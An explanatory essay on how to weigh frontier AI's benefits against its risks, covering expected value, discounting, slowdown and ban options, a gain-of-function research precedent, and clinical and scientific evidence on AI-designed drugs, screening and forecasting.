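# Do the benefits of advancing AI outweigh its risks? How to weigh a technology's good and bad consequences under uncertainty

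## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time and the work of making stronger ones. Several companies doing this work aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The systems developed along the way may cure diseases, speed up science and raise incomes around the world. They may also cause catastrophes, the worst being human extinction, because people misuse them or lose control of them. Should society keep making AI more capable, and how fast, if doing so may both save and end a great many lives?

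Writers who have thought about this for decades give opposite answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and call for a global ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, even on pessimistic assumptions about its dangers. These writers disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a disaster is, and partly about method, such as what to compare AI with and how to treat a small chance of losing everything. In a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, the economist Charles Jones observes that a world in which AI raises growth enormously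 may also be the world in which its existential dangers are real, so one cannot simply be hopeful about the benefits and relaxed about the risks.

As of December 2026, AI can do some work that no human had managed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI has improved just as quickly at breaking into computers. In April a model for the first time completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended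 company network, designed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By December 1, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the models did more in these tests than the public can easily get them to do.

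### Basic ideas

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of everyone dying equals 82 million expected deaths. We can use this figure to compare the gamble with losses that are certain, or with other gambles. It isn't a prediction that 82 million people will die, because in this example either everyone survives or everyone dies.

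By this calculation, a 1 percent chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 82 million people, which not everyone will accept. Suppose someone with 40 years left to live is offered a fair coin flip that doubles their remaining life to 80 years on heads and ends it today on tails. Few people would take the offer, even though the average is 40 years either way. This preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff is called risk aversion.

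Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which converts income into the good it does for the person who has it. The function flattens as income rises, since an extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common form is u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where c is consumption and γ (gamma) measures the curvature; when γ = 1, the logarithm of c is used instead. If a coin flip would double your income on heads, you would risk losing all of it on tails with γ = 0, up to half with γ = 1, and up to a third with γ = 2. In Jones's growth model, the choice of γ can determine whether people should accept any extinction risk from AI.

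A lasting danger can be usefully measured by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through 40 years is 0.99^40, or about 0.67, which leaves a 33 percent chance of disaster. If the hazard never changes, the average wait until the event is 1 divided by the hazard. Bostrom applies this to medicine. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. If superintelligence could keep everyone at that rate, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years, compared with the 40 or so that the average person now has left.

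How much that number matters depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms get less weight. At 3 percent, a year of life 30 years from now counts for 0.41 of a year today, and one a century away for about 0.05. One reason to discount a later benefit is the chance of dying before it arrives, but Bostrom's models already include that chance. To avoid counting it twice, he considers only pure time preference, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. Without discounting, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. With discounting and a constant hazard in both cases, the discounted length of a life is 1 divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. At 3 percent that gives about 33 years for the long life and 18 for the ordinary one, so the advantage shrinks from a factor of 35 to less than 2. This helps explain why, in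 Bostrom's calculations, discounting favours waiting when life after superintelligence is longer but no better from day to day.

An option's benefits and risks are differences from a baseline, which is what would happen if one did not take it. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients die after an operation. The operation was a mistake if only 5 would have died without it, and a success if 20 would have. Much of the disagreement over AI is about the baseline. Critics have likened developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, which one can safely decline to play. Bostrom objects that humanity has no such safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies are bringing their own dangers. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but without it faces a small daily risk of death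 from a disease that will eventually be fatal.

The comparison to surgery suits individuals better than it suits humanity. Everyone now alive will die without some medical revolution, but the species can survive for as long as new people replace the old. For someone who cares mainly about the survival of humankind, the patient is humanity, which is in much better health, so there is less reason to rush into surgery.

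Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A disaster that killed 99 percent of people would leave 82 million survivors, who might rebuild. If it killed them too, the death toll would rise by only about 1 percent, but there would be no later generations. People have long disputed whether those generations should count, and the answer greatly affects how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with survivors.

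AI is one of several sources of existential risk, which complicates the case for delaying it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that postponing superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats, such as those from synthetic biology, which a superintelligence might have removed. These other threats are a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. Launching superintelligence is a transition risk, which humanity incurs once by moving to a new situation. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, a two-year delay adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the launch risk by more than that. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined,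 and to increase it when the risk from AI is relatively low.

### The origin of risk-benefit comparison

Formal comparison of a technology's benefits with its risks owes much to the American engineer Chauncey Starr and his 1969 paper "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". Starr wanted to know how much risk society accepts for a given benefit. He inferred the answer from national accident records rather than by asking people, a method known as revealed preferences. He assumed that the records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide later decisions. He compared miners' accident rates with their wages. For the wider public, he estimated the benefits and deaths from activities people choose, such as skiing, and from those they can hardly avoid, such as living with electric power. The public appeared to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times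 greater than imposed ones. Acceptable risk also appeared to rise with the third power of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for how much of any other risk was tolerable.

These figures proved fragile when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data. Most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger, and once they subtracted a basic wage of two dollars an hour, the third-power relation between pay and risk became nearly linear. For voluntary activities in general, risk rose with benefit to the power 1.8. The curve for imposed risks rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, Starr had placed arbitrarily because it had no associated benefit. Without that point, the power was about six. Curves with such different powers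 cross, so there is no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them. The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while an equally defensible method gave about $100. Starr had hedged his results, but later users often left the hedges out.

Otway and Cohen did accept that personal control, and the chance to avoid a danger altogether, are important to whether people tolerate it. This applies to AI too, since nobody can opt out of living in a world with superintelligence the way they can opt out of skiing. An extinction risk from AI is therefore about as involuntary as a risk can be, and one would expect the public to demand that it be very small. Starr's method is harder to apply to AI because it depends on accident records, which may mislead even where they exist, and superintelligence has none. Economists can instead build a model, state its assumptions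 and calculate what follows from them. Clancy (2023) does this for science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Clancy accepts that scientific progress has been very good for humanity so far, and asks what it is worth if it also enables bad actors to cause engineered pandemics that are more frequent and deadly than earlier ones.

### A two-year slowdown

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a two-year slowdown of frontier AI development. People could keep using existing models, but each further advance would come two years later. The baseline is the pace developers would set for themselves. The choice is not entirely hypothetical, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a law to limit the speed of frontier development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he opposes a pause.

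At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people will die during a two-year slowdown. If the postponed AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, the slowdown leads to about 1.2 million more deaths. If the slowdown also lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, and the government should go ahead with it. But if the AI would have prevented 10% of the deaths, the slowdown leads to 12.4 million more deaths, and the government should not go ahead. These percentages are only illustrative. The calculation also leaves out higher incomes, people not yet born and the possibility that developers in other countries would carry on at full speed.

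To make a decision it can defend, the government has to define its options, estimate the benefits and risks of each, and express them in a common unit. It also has to decide whose interests count and how to choose when nobody knows the probabilities. It can then decide how fast AI development should go and when to wait, and assess claims that AI is worth its risks.

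## Setting out the options to be compared

We can't say whether AI does more good than harm without saying what we are comparing it with. Today's AI may be better or worse than a world in which nobody ever built a computer that could learn, but no government can choose that world. The government in our example can only choose whether frontier development goes faster or slower from here. It could conclude that AI has been good for humanity so far and still require the slowdown, or it could regret the invention of AI and decide against the slowdown because slowing down now would make things worse.

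Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The odds depend on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A single figure for "the risk of AI" is therefore an average over many ways of building it. People disagree about how far care can lower the odds. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, careful developers would do little better than careless ones, and the main choice would again be whether to build it.

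### The main options

Most proposals for frontier AI are versions of five options, which can also be combined.

| Option | What developers may do | What happens to the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Build stronger models as fast as money, chips and talent allow | They arrive as early as possible |
| Pacing | Keep building stronger models, but no faster than a set limit | Those that need stronger models arrive later |
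| Temporary pause | Run existing models, but train no stronger ones until a set date or until some condition holds | Those that need stronger models wait until the pause ends |
| Permanent stop | Run existing models and never train stronger ones | Those that need stronger models never arrive |
| Redirection | Build specialised or closely controlled systems instead of general, autonomous ones | Some arrive on time or sooner, others late or never |

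The two-year slowdown is a form of pacing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter measure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. The agreement would forbid any new training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, so the halt would preserve the benefits these already bring.

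The halt would end when developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. If nobody worked out how, the halt would become permanent. Scher and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of their option. The world would forgo useful capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and the powers needed for enforcement could help authoritarian rulers. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

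"Slow down AI" is too vague to compare with other options. Estimating its effects requires knowing which models it covers, who enforces it, how long it lasts and what would end it.

### What a slowdown takes away

Economists distinguish the total effect of something from its marginal effect, the difference made by having a little more or less of it. All the good that AI will ever do is a total effect, whereas a two-year slowdown changes only when some of that good arrives.

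Suppose that at full speed, new medicines developed with AI would start saving 10 million lives a year ten years from now. Within 50 years from now, they would save 400 million. With the slowdown, they would start two years later and save 380 million, which is 20 million fewer, or 5 percent of the total. In general, the loss up to any date equals the benefits that full speed would have brought in the two years before that date. If the yearly benefit levels off, the loss is the length of the delay multiplied by that benefit. If the yearly benefit keeps growing, the loss depends on how far ahead one looks.

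Twenty million deaths are still a very large loss. The slowdown only delays the medicines for humanity as a whole, but the people who die waiting never get them. A delayed benefit can also come too late for everyone, such as a vaccine that arrives after the pandemic is over.

Delaying a technology postpones its risks but does not by itself reduce them. If superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone whenever it is launched, a two-year delay gives people two more years before they face that risk but leaves it at 10 percent. The risk falls only if people use the time to reduce it, for example by finding better safety methods, passing laws or strengthening defences. People who favour a delay therefore need to explain what would happen during it.

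### How the answer depends on who decides

When a researcher resigns from an AI company, the company hires someone else, so the field loses a full researcher's work only briefly. The resignation matters to the extent that the replacement takes time to find, or is less able or less careful. Resigning could therefore slow AI development slightly, but it could also make AI slightly more dangerous.

Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Amodei defends Anthropic's work by comparing the AI industry with what it would be without Anthropic. In his account, rivals adopt the company's safety practices because these attract recruits and customers, an effect he calls a race to the top. He concedes that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on whether its influence on safety outweighs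 the added speed, and nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic to find out. Amodei believes the company's record supports its strategy, though as its chief executive he has a stake in the answer.

How much a state can slow AI development depends largely on how far ahead its developers are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If rivals kept to their own pace, a two-year American slowdown would then hold back the world's frontier by only about six months, after which Chinese models would lead. If China joined, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up, so the two countries could together achieve most of a two-year slowdown. A much longer slowdown would require nearly every country capable of frontier work to join.

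Suppose that our government is the American one and acts alone, so that the slowdown delays AI by only six months. About 31 million people die in that time. If the delayed AI would have prevented 1 percent of these deaths, the slowdown results in about 310,000 deaths, compared with 1.2 million for a two-year delay. The safety gain also shrinks, perhaps by more than three quarters, because the developers who take the lead may be less careful than those who slowed down. The slowdown could even increase the risk. A policy that is right for a group of states can therefore be wrong for a state acting alone.

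### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Developers often defend their work by saying that others would do it anyway. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him.

The claim is plausible in the long run. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless science and technology effectively come to a halt, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. But this can take a long time. Leonardo da Vinci imagined an aircraft lifted by a screw centuries before anyone built a helicopter. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it wasn't built until 1991. To excuse building a dangerous model this year,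 a company needs the much stronger claim that someone else would build an equally dangerous one about as soon.

This is more likely when there are many developers. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of ten developers, judging independently, has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With 50 developers it is 92 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it affects even groups whose members all mean well. They can remedy it by sharing what they know and deciding together.

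States can sometimes stop others from developing or using a technology. Sandberg finds that bans have largely worked for human cloning and blinding laser weapons, but have worked badly for recreational drugs and for American encryption exports in the 1990s. Bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Frontier AI is a mixed case. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. But demand is enormous, many companies and several states are involved, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

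None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) points out that how much this matters depends on the danger. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because the damage grows with the amount released, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, an imperfect ban would only delay the danger, although the delay might still be valuable.

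Even where the argument is true, it is a limited excuse. If five companies are in a race that has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that chance stays the same if any one of them drops out, each can truthfully say that its leaving would not change the risk. But the danger would disappear if all five left, so each has good reason to seek an agreement and to promise to stop if the others do. All states acting together cannot use the excuse, because nobody else would be left to build the technology.

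The argument also reduces the credit a company can claim for a model's benefits. If a rival would have released an equivalent model a month later, the company has brought both the benefits and the harms forward by a month. The argument also doesn't show that building the model is the best use of the company's people and money, which could go into safety research instead. And many people think that some acts are wrong even if others would do them anyway. For example, few would excuse a hired killer on the grounds that the client could have hired someone else.

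### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Governments and funders can influence the order in which technologies arrive as well as the overall pace. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He thought a complete ban on a commercially valuable technology was probably impossible, but that people could still affect when it arrived. In biotechnology, for example, they could try to ensure that vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors arrive before new biological weapons.

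*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), later published as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), turned this idea into an approach for governments, research funders and companies. It recommends looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and asking which of them reduce the risks of others. A safety technology, such as an electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, modifies the risky technology. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, limits the damage without changing the risky technology. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less risk.

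Solar power also shows that early support can be worthwhile. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so early buyers, who paid high prices, helped make them cheaper. Sandberg adds that speeding up a protective technology is politically easier than banning a dangerous one. It also needs less agreement, since one willing funder may be enough even if all the others wrongly reject it.

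The approach works only if people can tell in advance which technologies will reduce risk, and they sometimes misjudge this badly. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects the approach to be less reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is an extreme example, because a model that helps researchers find software flaws also helps criminals find them.

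Even Bostrom's own ranking was open to dispute. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could reduce many other risks. He particularly wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Sandberg thinks disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a way to make it safe, so safety methods should come first. These positions are compatible if safety research can move quickly. If it cannot, the choice depends on McAleese's comparison of the launch risk with the other risks.

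### Specialised AI as an alternative

Redirection is attractive because it could provide most of AI's benefits without its worst risks. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes that humanity not build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguirre defines AGI as AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is very capable but narrow. Systems with two of the three properties are more useful and more dangerous than these, and would need careful management. Aguirre would forbid only systems with all three, and calls the rest Tool AI.

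In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Medicine's existing biologists and chemists could achieve a great deal with better instruments. Developers could also link several limited systems into a more powerful one whose workings people can follow. For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants guarantees like those engineers give for other dangerous machines, with a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a justification for it. Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

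Aguirre thinks waiting is worthwhile because humanity can still build AGI later, when it is safe, and almost everyone will then enjoy the rewards, whereas a catastrophe would be final. This argument is reasonable for a wait of a few years but not several decades. At present death rates, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait and nearly 1.9 billion during a thirty-year one.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also favour tool-like systems over autonomous agents, but mainly because they expect an economy devoted to endless growth to develop advanced AI dangerously.

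Critics of redirection reply that the largest gains need general systems. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) describes machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Such machines might raise economic growth by several orders of magnitude and free people from biological ageing. A better microscope cannot do this if progress depends on a limited number of human scientists to decide what to look at. However, the paper assumes that superintelligence would have these powers and does not try to prove it.

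Recent results partly support the reply. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a general-purpose model, so generality seems to help with very hard research. But a mathematician was using the model, which suggests that people can get such results without handing research to autonomous machines. The proof also makes Aguirre's boundary harder to apply. Tool AI was supposed to include general systems "at human but not superhuman level", and a model that proves what no mathematician could is past that level in at least one field. How much medicine would lose from redirection depends on what is holding it back. General systems could make a great difference if the main obstacle is a shortage of ideas, but specialised tools might do nearly as well if it is the time needed to test drugs on patients.

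### A precedent in virus research

The US government has already reviewed whether safer work could provide the benefits of a dangerous line of research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. Most are harmless, but in 2012 two groups published experiments in which a few mutations allowed a deadly bird flu virus to spread through the air between mammals. After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, none involving gain-of-function experiments, the government paused new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scientists could still study natural strains. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB 2015) drew up a framework for weighing risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific and a separate ethical analysis from Selgelid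 (2016).

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), Gryphon estimated the risk from laboratory accidents by multiplying the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that the outbreak would escape local control, and then by the harm a global outbreak would do. It compared each modified virus with natural strains to find the change in risk. Making bird flu more transmissible between people greatly increased the risk, because natural bird flu spreads too poorly among humans to cause a pandemic. A virus that spread as easily as a pandemic flu and killed at least 5 percent of those infected would be more dangerous than any known natural strain.

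The team had no good way to predict deliberate attacks, so it instead calculated that one secret infection of a member of the public every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. Because of past thefts and similar incidents, the team concluded that laboratories should take security as seriously as safety.

The team assessed the benefits without putting numbers on them. It collected the arguments for and against the research, interviewed scientists and asked whether other methods could achieve the same results. These methods included computer simulations, experiments with parts of viruses, and weakened strains. Some benefits, such as faster-growing flu viruses for making vaccines and resistant viruses for testing new drugs, depended on gain-of-function work. For others, such as advice on which drugs to use against seasonal flu, Casagrande reports that other approaches might serve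 as well.

The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) praised Gryphon's study as thorough but identified serious gaps. Gryphon gave mostly relative risks, because nobody could reliably estimate the absolute risk of working with natural strains. The importance of an increase depends on the size of the original risk, and even a tenfold increase may be unimportant if that risk is tiny. Gryphon assigned no probabilities to the benefits, so the board could not directly compare a project's risks with its benefits. Gryphon also examined the risks of the alternatives less thoroughly than their benefits. Outsiders had little opportunity to find further problems. Klotz had less than a month to respond to a thousand pages and limited *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015) to one chapter.

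The choice of baseline also affected the results. For pandemic flu, Gryphon used the 1918 virus, which is already so dangerous that hardly any modification makes it much worse. The same experiments would have looked riskier with a milder strain as the baseline.

The NSABB Working Group proposed additional review for the small share of gain-of-function experiments that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It concluded that some experiments should not go ahead, but it did not judge gain-of-function research as a whole. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and adopted a case-by-case review of this kind.

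A government considering the AI slowdown could likewise estimate how much each further advance adds to the risk and whether a safer system could provide the same benefit. It would face the same difficulty with the baseline. The next model may seem only slightly more dangerous than one that can already break into the AISI's hardest test network with its safeguards off. A government that compares each model only with the one before it could approve a long series of small steps that it would have rejected as a single large one.

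### Common errors

A common error is to list the dangers of one option and treat the alternative as risk-free. The comparison of AI to Russian roulette is an example, because it implies that not building AI is as safe as not playing. Opponents of a pause make the same error if they list the harms of delay and treat developing AI at full speed as safe.

Another error is to present an all-or-nothing choice for or against "AI", without specifying particular models, limits or dates. A typical example is citing software that reads X-rays as a reason not to restrict the training of frontier models, even though the restriction would not affect that software.

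People also attribute all of AI's benefits to faster development. One test is to halve the proposed delay and see whether the claimed loss changes. Someone who says a two-year slowdown would deprive humanity of the cure for cancer, and would say the same of a one-year slowdown, has counted the whole value of the cure instead of the value of having it sooner. Supporters of a slowdown make a similar mistake when they credit it with removing the entire risk of extinction. If the risk is 10 percent at full speed and 9 percent with the slowdown, the slowdown prevents 82 million expected deaths, not 820 million.

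## Estimating the benefits: medicine, science and growth

Most of the hoped-for benefits of AI are still to come. A government can better judge forecasts of those benefits if it first looks at what AI has already done for patients and scientists, and which kind of AI did it.

### AI in clinical trials

Some of the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program first scored the images, and a second radiologist read only those it rated high-risk. The researchers counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and tend to be aggressive. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives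 the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this result as a 12 percent reduction, which is more than the trial can establish. The trial shows that screening with AI is about as good as double reading and takes 44 percent less reading work, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce. Screening with AI also caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and didn't raise more false alarms. Nobody has yet measured whether using AI this way saves lives. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, the study's senior author, calls the interval cancer rate a very good surrogate for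 deaths from breast cancer. The program was a specialised image reader, so our two-year slowdown would not have affected it.

Drugs take longer to test. Rentosertib, one of the most advanced to come out of AI research, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. No existing drug can reverse it. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Between 72 and 83 percent of patients on the drug had an adverse event, depending on the dose, compared with 71 percent on placebo. Liver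 problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

The researchers also measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a deep breath. Among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). Among the 17 on placebo, the average change was a fall of 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6). A rise is remarkable because the disease normally only gets worse. But the groups were tiny, and the difference between them could be due to chance. It was about 119 millilitres, with a margin of error of about 130 either way, by a rough calculation from the two intervals.

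Xu and colleagues concluded that rentosertib merits larger and longer trials. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received it in a phase III trial. Such trials are large. The phase III trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, enrolled 1,177 patients in 36 countries and measured their lung function over 52 weeks (AJMC, 2025). Even if rentosertib works, most patients will probably wait years for it.

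Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, may be approved sooner. After 16 weeks, 35 percent of patients taking it had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent of those taking an approved drug that acts on the same protein. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It is debatable whether zasocitinib is an AI drug, since Dermatology Times describes its design as AI-assisted, while Schrödinger, whose software helped to design it, calls its platform physics-based in Extrapolations. Either way, computers helped chemists find a better molecule for a target that biologists already knew.

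### Where AI-designed drugs succeed and fail

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials. In phase I a small group of people take the drug to see whether it is safe. In phase II doctors look for signs that it works in patients, and in phase III they test this in a much larger group. Analysts at Boston Consulting Group followed drugs from companies built around AI in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Between 80 and 90 percent succeeded in phase I, compared with the usual 40 to 65 percent. The sample was small, with 21 successes out of 24 according to *Redefining drug discovery*. In phase II about 40 percent succeeded, which is no better than usual.

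More recent figures look similar. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies succeeded in phase I, well above the rate for similar companies that did not use AI. The two groups did equally well in phase II, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare.

Santoro (2026) explains the pattern by distinguishing two ways a drug can fail. The molecule may be bad, for instance because it is toxic, which is mainly what phase I exposes. Or the biological idea behind it may be wrong, so that blocking the chosen protein does nothing for the disease, which is mainly what phase II exposes. AI is good at designing molecules because chemistry has firm rules and plentiful data. But choosing the right protein requires knowing what causes the disease, which researchers only partly understand.

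AI may deserve less credit even for the phase I results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI projects pursue well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's data are consistent with this, since the largest group of AI-enabled drugs used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of target choice would require comparing drugs aimed at the same targets.

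The value of a higher phase I success rate is easy to overestimate. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, regulators eventually approve about 7.9 percent of the drugs that enter phase I. If AI raises the phase I success rate from 50 to 85 percent and later success rates stay the same, the share approved rises to about 13 percent (7.9 × 85/50). A company then needs to start seven or eight drugs for each approval instead of about 13. But it still needs as many phase II and phase III trials per approval, and these cost the most. Santoro puts the average cost at about $4 million for phase I, $13 million for phase II, and $20 million or often far more for phase III. If AI instead doubled the phase II success rate, companies would need half as many phase II trials per approved drug.

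Some AI drug programmes have failed. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped its leading AI-discovered drug after early signs of benefit did not last. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped a programme when a competitor's data suggested it would not work. When Santoro wrote in 2026, no drug discovered by AI had yet won approval.

Protein-structure prediction has changed laboratory work more than treatment. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding this shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the chain's sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers who used the model submitted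 over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Clinical articles were also twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as to cite typical work in structural biology. Some of these differences may reflect who uses the model, because more active laboratories probably adopt new tools first.

Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that fits it, but doesn't show whether blocking the protein will make a patient better. AlphaFold therefore fits the pattern in the trials. It has made one step of drug discovery much easier, but the later steps still take most of the time and money.

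### Results outside medicine

AI has advanced fastest where people can check answers quickly. Mathematics is an extreme case, because a computer can verify every step of a proof. A model can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, without waiting for an experiment. The Lean and Mathlib communities took only a day to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. The proof has no direct medical benefit, but it is strong evidence that frontier models can now help people solve problems that had defeated the best experts for more than a century.

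Weather forecasters can also test their predictions quickly, by comparing each forecast with the actual weather within days. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model trained on about 40 years of weather records. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90 percent of the measures they compared, and took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. Better warnings of storms and heatwaves save lives, and they don't need clinical trials first. But GraphCast, like AlphaFold, is a specialised model, so its success supports Aguirre's case for specialised AI at least as much as the case for frontier development.

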